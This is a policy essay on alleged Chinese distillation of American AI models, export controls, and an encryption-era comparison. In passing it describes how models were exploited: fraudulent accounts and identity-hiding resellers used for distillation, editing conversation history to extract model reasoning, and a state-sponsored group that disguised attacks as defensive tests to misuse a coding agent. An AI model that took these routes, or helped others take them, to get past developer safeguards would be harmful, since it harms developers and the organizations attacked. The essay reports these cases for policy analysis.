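In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of, and in September it named seven Chinese labs that it said had distilled Claude. It attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, which targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

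That month, the NSA, CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) and the FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had made distillation the "core" of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and reached American models through resellers that hid the customer's identity.

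Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, replied that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry credited its companies' progress to basic research and sustained investment (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Neither reply dealt with the fraudulent accounts. The ministry's explanation and the American allegations could both be partly true, because a company can do a great deal of its own research while copying a rival's answers.

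### How much did the Chinese models gain from it?

The published figures are counts of exchanges, which are a poor measure of what the Chinese models learned. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens and a large model trains on 15 trillion.

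1. The 16 million exchanges from February would yield 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the training data.
2. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would yield about 300 billion, or 2 percent.

On these assumptions, distillation did not supply most of the training data, but it could still have mattered a great deal. Developers teach skills like programming and careful reasoning late in training, with far less text than they use earlier.

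The allegation most relevant to the June order is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made it in July, and the security agencies repeated it in September. But because of the June shutdown, Fable had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Moonshot could have collected many of Fable's answers in that time and used them to finish the model, but it must have done most of the training without them. The agencies also listed older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for much longer.

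The agencies' account of DeepSeek appears to contain an error. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January of that year. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models. The error does not disprove the wider allegation, but it is a reason to distrust the details of which American model helped train which Chinese one.

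### Dependence on American chips

The evidence that Chinese developers have used American chips is firmer, because DeepSeek itself reported training R1's base model on Nvidia's H800. It is less clear whether they still depend on the newest American chips. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

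Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their hardware the day it came out, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). This suggests that customers could keep using Chinese models without American chips. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek could train a competitive successor without them, because training a model takes much more computing than running one.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced computing outside China. The new limits and American developers' measures against distillation were delaying major Chinese models, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, might not appear until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI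 Models*.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expected this to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A longer interval between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. A model that is two months behind at release would be eight months behind if its developer released nothing better for six months, and 14 months behind after 12 months. Buyers can switch to another company's newer model, so the lag for Chinese models as a group would grow by less, unless the same restrictions delayed every Chinese developer.

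### Would restricting American models slow the foreign ones?

The foreign availability argument usually rests on the assumption that export controls don't affect foreign supply. That assumption is wrong if Chinese developers need American models to keep up, because a control on an American model could also delay the foreign substitute. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by three months with distillation and would trail by nine months without it. Officials who looked only at the current lag would expect a control to deny foreign buyers an ability for three months, but a perfectly enforced control would deny it for nine.

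This is a serious reply, but it assumes that the control would stop distillation. Anthropic already barred access from China, and the Chinese labs allegedly got in by lying about who they were. A license requirement would not stop them from lying. Detecting them and making the model's answers less useful for distillation matter more. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history in October 2026, which limited their ability to extract the model's reasoning.

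Chinese companies can also buy other people's conversations with American models, which is harder to prevent than direct distillation (Martindale 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The models that the security agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Anyone can download it, so screening customers would not help. The surest way to prevent distillation is to withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June, but then Americans lose access too.

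The best evidence of how much distillation matters would come from training the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without. A university could try this on a small scale with an existing open-weight model. Moonshot could do it on a large scale, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

Researchers could also watch whether the lag grows in 2027. A longer lag would suggest dependence on the United States, but it would not show how much of the delay came from losing distillation, because Washington restricted overseas computing within weeks of Anthropic's new safeguards. Comparing companies might help separate the two effects. A Chinese lab with enough chips at home would lose access to American models' answers but not to computing, so its progress would be a better guide to the value of distillation.

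The lag could also grow because American developers sped up. The case that Chinese models depend on American ones would be stronger if the Chinese models fell behind mainly in the skills their developers had allegedly copied, such as programming.

### Could Beijing stop the supply?

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The controls would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies could still export the restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

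The core technology of a large AI model would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions, according to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first figure matches the fixed threshold in the American diffusion rule. The third condition would cover most Chinese models good enough to support a foreign availability claim against a control on an American frontier model.

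The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Rong expected this exemption to cover the published versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, even though both have more than 2 trillion parameters, and of DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though it ranks in the top ten. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model of similar size, would not qualify.

A new model is not public until its developer releases it, so the exemption may not protect the release itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministries proposed simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests they want open releases to continue but with a say in them. Beijing had been considering such controls since at least July, when the Commerce Ministry reportedly discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to the Trivium China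 Podcast.

The proposed controls do not cover access over the internet, so a foreign company could keep sending prompts to a Chinese model even if Beijing blocked the release of its weights. But the model's developer could cut that company off, as Anthropic did with Fable's users in June.

In a July speech, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a sign that Beijing has not decided how to balance these goals. He reasons that officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they must not have considered the risks unacceptable.

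Webster thinks the danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds. The draft controls would already restrict technology for using AI to find software flaws and prohibit the export of technology for using it to generate malicious code. Chinese open-weight models were still well behind the best American ones at hacking when American and British officials tested them in July. Beijing might therefore stop the releases just as Chinese models became good enough at hacking to meet Part 768's quality criterion.

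Chinese developers have their own reasons to keep publishing their models' weights. Open releases attract investors and talent. A shortage of chips also makes it hard to serve customers while training the next model, and publishing the weights lets customers run the model on other companies' computers. American chip controls may therefore slow Chinese developers while giving them a reason to keep their models open.

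The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) described Beijing as showing that it could cut off the supply of open models, though it had not yet done so. While the rules remain a draft, the ministries require companies to register exports of the listed technologies. A foreign buyer can rely on the weights it already has but now has less reason to assume that future weights will be released.

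### What did Washington consider after Kimi K3?

The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open models after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Officials also reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and adding Moonshot to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods and technology.

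Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, according to Sharma. Several signatories had money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run such models, and Meta, which has published its own. That does not make the warning wrong, but it helps explain why companies that compete with Chinese developers would oppose restricting them.

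Washington had also hesitated before Kimi K3. By mid-June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Zhou found in mid-October that the administration had listed no Chinese company for distillation and had no comprehensive policy against it.

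It did restrict the government's own use of Chinese models. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products, including other companies' products built with DeepSeek, and to remove the ones they had. The order was dated July 24, but the department did not publish it until October 20, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). Congress had already ordered DeepSeek's removal from Pentagon systems in December 2025.

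| Measure | Likely effect on foreign buyers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on US government purchases | None | In force for DeepSeek |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Small, because they can use hosts outside the United States | Considered, with no reported order |
| Entity List designation | Could slow future models by cutting developers off from American technology | None over distillation by mid-October |
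| Sanctions on developers | Could deprive developers of money and partners | None reported over open models |
| Limits on overseas computing | Could slow future models | Commerce rule issued in November |

The State Department did sanction five Chinese companies and investment entities on October 19, but that case concerned trade secrets that a former engineer stole from Google, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

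The limits on computing are the only measure Washington adopted that is likely to reduce what a foreign army can download next year. The purchasing bans may protect American agencies' data, but a claim of foreign availability does not depend on whether those agencies use the product.

### Why existing weights stay available

Even a complete ban on new releases would leave Kimi K3.1 Pro in circulation, so controls on abilities it already has would still be ineffective. But the model would fall further behind as American models improved, and the ban would gradually make controls on newer abilities useful again. This is why Sharma argues that countries using Chinese models depend on the next release rather than on the weights they already have.

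MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a government can restrict published weights, contrary to the common view. People usually download them from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban could reach all of these companies. He expects that ordinary companies and users would be deterred from using a dangerous model if it were available only through underground channels.

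That may be true, but a foreign intelligence service would be harder to deter. It could use a copy it already had or download one from a server in China. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach such places, and he proposes cooperation with other governments, particularly China's.

### Could the United States negotiate the supply away?

Whenever the President overrode a finding of foreign availability, the EAA required the government to try, for up to 18 months, to negotiate an end to that availability. Such negotiations made sense when the United States was trying to keep West German machine tools from the Soviet Union, for example, but they make little sense if China is both the supplier and the target, because Beijing would have to agree to deny Chinese models to its own army.

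An agreement with China could help if the target were Russia or a criminal group. Both the United States and China have reasons to keep powerful hacking tools from criminals, and the draft controls would give China a legal way to restrict those tools. MacCarthy proposed using US-China talks on AI safety, due in September, to start cooperating against dangerous models. But the United States would be asking China to restrict Chinese companies while accusing those same companies of theft and denying them chips. In September, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, Martindale reported.

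ECRA seeks cooperation through the international export control groups, but China, the main supplier of leading open-weight models, does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so an agreement there could not bind it.

The EAA's timetable would also be too slow for AI. A foreign open-weight model overtook Fable 5 in general ability less than five months after the June order, so the item under negotiation could be obsolete long before the EAA's 18 months were up. Like the 1998 Wassenaar agreement on encryption, a deal would affect only future exports, so Beijing would have to stop a model before its developer published the weights. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Beijing would have had only 12 days after the launch to do so.

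## Does the encryption argument carry over to AI models?

The argument carries over well to abilities that a foreign open-weight model already has. It is much weaker for the newest abilities of the best American models, because foreign developers take months to match those, and officials may want only a few months' delay.

### What do the two cases share?

People who compare AI models to encryption usually start with the fact that both can be copied. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount how encryption spread through academic publication and open-source software until, by 2000, the US government had dropped most of its restrictions. They argue that open-weight models raise a new form of the same problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that such models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" and concludes that governments should regulate hardware instead.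 Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, adds that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods.

In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) applies the encryption argument to the June order against Anthropic. Around 2001, while living in Sri Lanka, Weeraman bought a CD of the OpenBSD operating system and a T-shirt with the source code of its Blowfish cipher on the back. Programmers had written that code in Germany, outside the reach of American rules. Weeraman argues that the encryption controls bound only American vendors and their overseas customers, because strong encryption was already available abroad, and that the June order repeated the mistake.

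This case is strong for published weights, but the June order restricted closed models. In the 1990s critics argued that American programs left the country on floppy disks and that foreign companies sold programs of their own. Only the second argument carries over to a closed model, because customers never receive the weights and so cannot copy them. Corgea, a company that argues for the analogy on its blog, concedes that a hosted model has "a real chokepoint", which makes a restriction easier to enforce than it was for encryption. Chinese developers allegedly got past that chokepoint with fraudulent accounts, but Anthropic could close those accounts once it found them, which was not possible with copies of PGP.

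Satellite navigation may be a closer precedent for closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years and, after stopping in 2000, kept the power to deny it in a crisis. The mere possibility of denial led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. A government can therefore control a service effectively for a long time and still drive other countries to replace it. Replacing an American AI model is easier, because a customer can already download a Chinese one, though it may not be as good.

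| | Strong encryption in the 1990s | Closed frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How a foreigner gets the American item | Copies a program | Sends requests to the developer or its partners |
| When a foreign substitute is good enough | When eavesdroppers can't break it | Depends on the task, and often on what defenders have |
| What officials want to prevent | General use of a protective tool | Attacks, or the loss of a lead over China |
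| When the substitute arrives | Already on sale by 1993 | Months after the American model |
| How often the question reopens | Rarely | With each new frontier model |

### When is a substitute good enough?

A cipher only has to defeat the people trying to read the messages. In 1996 the student's $83,000 computer could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. A machine a billion times faster would need about 13 quadrillion years to try every 128-bit key. A company that bought a well-made foreign program with a 128-bit cipher in 1999 therefore had little reason to care whether an American program offered 256 bits. Ciphers can become breakable over time, as DES did, but a strong one stays secure enough for years.

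Customers pay extra for a frontier model because it is ahead of the others, so a foreign model can be excellent and still not be comparable. But by one measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a fair substitute for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming work, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

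But Moonshot had removed data about hacking from the model's training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5 percent. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A foreign developer was thus deliberately limiting the ability that had worried American officials, whereas foreign encryption companies had advertised the long keys that American companies could not export.

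The precautions lowered the model's score by less than ten points, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than the model before it. Critics of the controls can fairly reply that a second-best model is good enough for many purposes. A criminal who wants to write convincing scam emails needs a model that writes well, and a better one would add little. The same may be true of dangerous biology, where withholding a more capable model achieves much less once a freely available one gives enough help to make a pathogen.

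An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by trying more often. AISI estimated that a full attempt at the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed that attack in one attempt out of ten. If its attempts cost the same as GLM-5.2's, a success would cost about $460 on average, which is cheap for a break-in. However, a real company might notice the nine failed attempts, while the simulation had no penalty for setting off alarms. More attempts also may not help with a task the model can't do at all. Kimi K3 produced none of the most serious exploits for the 41 browser flaws.

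The analogy therefore works best for tasks with a fixed standard of success, like keeping a message secret, and poorly for contests, where a model's value depends on what the other side has. Hacking includes both kinds of task. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. If nobody fixes these weaknesses, an older open-weight model will find them just as well next year. But it may find nothing new in software that a company has already searched with a better model.

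### Which purpose would the foreign product defeat?

The encryption controls were meant to keep a protective tool out of general use, so a good foreign program with few users hardly undermined them. Controls on AI models mostly aim to deny a capability to attackers, who are few, will go to some trouble to get it, and may need only a single download.

Popularity therefore matters less for AI models than it did for encryption. An obscure foreign encryption product left the controls largely intact, but an equally obscure foreign AI model could defeat a control completely. A foreign model with millions of users might leave the control intact if it lacked the one ability the control was meant to restrict.

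| Foreign product | Purpose it defeats | Purpose it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| A good encryption program with few users | Keeping a terrorist group from encrypting its messages | Keeping most foreign messages readable |
| Kimi K3 as tested in July 2026 | Keeping criminals from automating attacks on small, weakly defended networks | Keeping them from automating the most serious browser exploits |
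| The Chinese programs said to match Mythos at finding flaws | Keeping a lead over China in finding flaws | Keeping such tools from criminals |

The last row assumes that the programs Lewis described in CEPA work as well as China announced.

A country can also lead a rival in influence. In August 2026, Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argued that controls may still delay China but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Chinese models had accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers had built more than 200,000 models from Qwen, a Chinese model family. The article opposed restrictions on American open-weight models, arguing that they would send developers to Chinese ones.

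If officials want the world to depend on American AI, a Chinese model that is six months behind can defeat that purpose if it is free and good enough, but a control meant to limit advanced hacking could still work despite that model's availability.

Like encryption, AI models can be used for protection, so controlling them has some of the same drawbacks. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* describes Anthropic's warning that Mythos can find flaws for defenders to fix and can also work out how to exploit them. A restriction therefore burdens defenders, and Corgea points out that attackers would not apply for an export license anyway.

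Developers of hosted models can distinguish between users in a way that encryption companies could not. A program that scrambles a hospital's records will scramble a terrorist's messages in the same way, whereas Anthropic can see what its customers ask for and can give trusted defenders a version with fewer safeguards. This sorting is far from perfect, because a request to find flaws in a piece of software looks much the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organizations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group had disguised the work as a test of defenses.

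### How many months does a control deny?

Suppose a foreign open-weight model will match an American model after a certain lag. A control on the American model can deny foreigners its abilities only from the day the control begins until the day the substitute arrives:

**months denied = lag − months since the American model appeared**

If the answer is negative, the control denies nothing. The table gives the answer for lags of three and seven months, roughly the recent estimates for general ability and for hacking.

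| Control begins | Months denied if the lag is three months | Months denied if the lag is seven months |
|---|---|---|
| The day the American model appears | 3 | 7 |
| Two months later | 1 | 5 |
| Four months later | 0 | 3 |
| Seven months later | 0 | 0 |

The control also has to stay in force. Commerce restricted Fable three days after its release, early enough to cover almost the whole lag, but it lifted the order after 18 days, so foreigners were denied Fable for only that long, whatever the length of the lag.

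The table also helps explain why officials might prefer a private letter to a public process. If they spend four months consulting other agencies and inviting comment, a three-month lag will have ended and a seven-month lag will be more than half over. Consultation might reveal that a control is pointless, but the delay could also make it pointless. Officials could avoid some of that delay by studying an American model before its release.

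By 1993, the DES cipher had been public for 16 years and foreign companies were already selling software that used it. Any lag had ended, so the formula gives zero months denied.

Yet the National Research Council found in 1996 that the controls had helped delay the use of strong encryption. Both results can be right, because the formula measures delay only until a substitute goes on sale, while the NSA cared about when people started using one. Ordinary office workers might take years to adopt a separate encryption program, but a foreign intelligence service that wants a hacking tool might start using a new open-weight model within days. So the formula understates what the encryption controls achieved, but it should be a fairly good guide for controls aimed at determined attackers.

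The formula also covers only one model at a time. Once foreign buyers had a cipher they could trust, there was little left for the control to keep from them, but American AI developers keep releasing better models. Suppose they release one every two months, the government restricts each for its first three months, and foreign developers always take three months to catch up. Foreigners would always have only what Americans had three months earlier. Each control would soon become useless, but the policy would keep working for as long as the lag lasted. It would also keep American companies from selling their newest models abroad, which are the ones they can charge the most for.

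Such a policy might also shorten the lag. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites research by Ernest Liu and colleagues on American controls that took effect against China in 2007. The controls reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. AI developers in China already have strong reasons to catch up, so an American ban might change their plans less than the 2007 controls changed those firms' plans. It could even slow them if they depend on distilling American models.

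### What can a few months buy?

Stout concludes that "at best, export controls buy time", and that their value depends on how the United States uses that time. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of using time deliberately. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found critical flaws on its own in every major operating system and browser.

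A three-month lag would have given defenders until about July 7 before an open-weight equivalent arrived, and a seven-month lag until about November 7. The three-month estimate was too pessimistic for the most serious exploits, which Kimi K3 still could not write on July 23. In mid-October, more than six months after the announcement, the best open-weight model scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's hacking index than GPT-5.5, another closed model from April. AISI had warned that its lag estimates could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

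The difference between three months and seven could matter a great deal. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws at once and programmers can fix 150 a month. If attackers get a similar model after three months, 550 flaws are still open, but if it takes them seven months, all have been fixed. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that AI systems are finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them. If so, many would still be open even after seven months.

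Fixing the code also isn't enough, because users have to install the new version. Epoch AI's work on Firefox showed that a defender who publishes a fix in the last week of the delay may be showing attackers where to look for the flaw.

Still, a flaw that a company fixes properly in May stays fixed when the open-weight model arrives in November. The benefit of the encryption controls was shorter-lived, because once an NSA target started using a good cipher, the agency could no longer read its new messages, however many old ones it had collected. A few months of delay may therefore be more valuable for AI than they were for encryption, as long as defenders use them to fix flaws.

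That supports choosing carefully who gets the model first, which an export control does badly. Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to organizations that could use it to secure software. The June order excluded people by nationality, so until Commerce eased it, it shut out both Russian spies and Canadians who maintained widely used software.

AISI calls the lag "a preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models, but many defenders don't. Stout argues that an American subscription at $200 a month can't protect billions of devices, and that open models running locally may be the only affordable way to do it. Moonshot makes a similar case for letting more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Defenders without access to the closed models lose by waiting for an open-weight one, though the delay may still leave them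 safer if that model helps attackers more than it helps them.

### Should it matter what else is available?

So far the comparison has assumed that a control is pointless if the same ability is available elsewhere. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, questions that assumption. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards that officials could use:

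- **Incremental risk:** control a model only if it materially expands what an adversary could already do with other tools.
- **Capability:** control a model because it has a dangerous ability, whatever else exists.

The two standards lead to opposite conclusions about the weakness in Fable that Amazon's researchers found. Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, so the finding was a poor reason for the June order under an incremental-risk standard. Kimi was irrelevant under a capability standard, but applying that standard consistently would have required officials to restrict every other American model that reproduced Fable's exploit in Anthropic's tests.

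This breadth is the main argument for the incremental standard. Nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. Hoefer writes that restricting abilities anyone can download burdens American companies and allies but denies a determined adversary very little.

The best argument for the capability standard is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. By the time officials prove that a model adds something new, it may be too late to restrict the model, so a cautious government might act before it is sure.

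That argument is strongest for published weights, which nobody can recall. Access to a hosted model is easier to reverse. A late control can't recover the exploits a customer has already obtained or the answers a rival has collected for distillation, but it still prevents further use. If a foreign company has already published an equivalent model, restricting the American one can't undo that release.

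A similar disagreement arose over encryption. The EAA's test resembled the incremental standard, except that it counted only foreign substitutes. In 1996 Clinton moved toward the capability standard by declaring that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products were available. But the NSA's concern about mass use was an incremental argument, because popular American software would have brought encryption to millions of people when only a few had found a foreign program. An incremental standard therefore has to specify whether "available" means that a determined person can get the item or that most people already use it.

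It also requires officials to know what exists around the world, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the technical capacity for this. The capability standard is easier to apply because officials only have to test the model under review. He expects them to favor it for that reason, whether or not it is the better standard.

Officials can do more than he suggests to assess public models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, before Moonshot had put out the weights. The assessment was rough, though, because its overall score for the model's hacking ability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. AISI also said that its tests of earlier open-weight models had probably understated their full ability slightly, because it had not tried to get the best out of them. Understating a foreign model's ability would lead officials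 to keep a control after a real equivalent had appeared. They would find it much harder to judge a Chinese model that its developer had never released.

Officials could also use the two standards in sequence. When an American model first shows a dangerous ability, they could restrict it on that basis alone, since an equivalent probably doesn't exist yet and searching for one would use up the lag before one appears. They could then lift the restriction when tests found that an open-weight model had caught up. The 2025 rule on weights worked roughly this way, but it compared training operations instead of abilities. CAISI already tests frontier models before their release, so much of what this approach needs is in place. According to Hoefer, there is still no published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.
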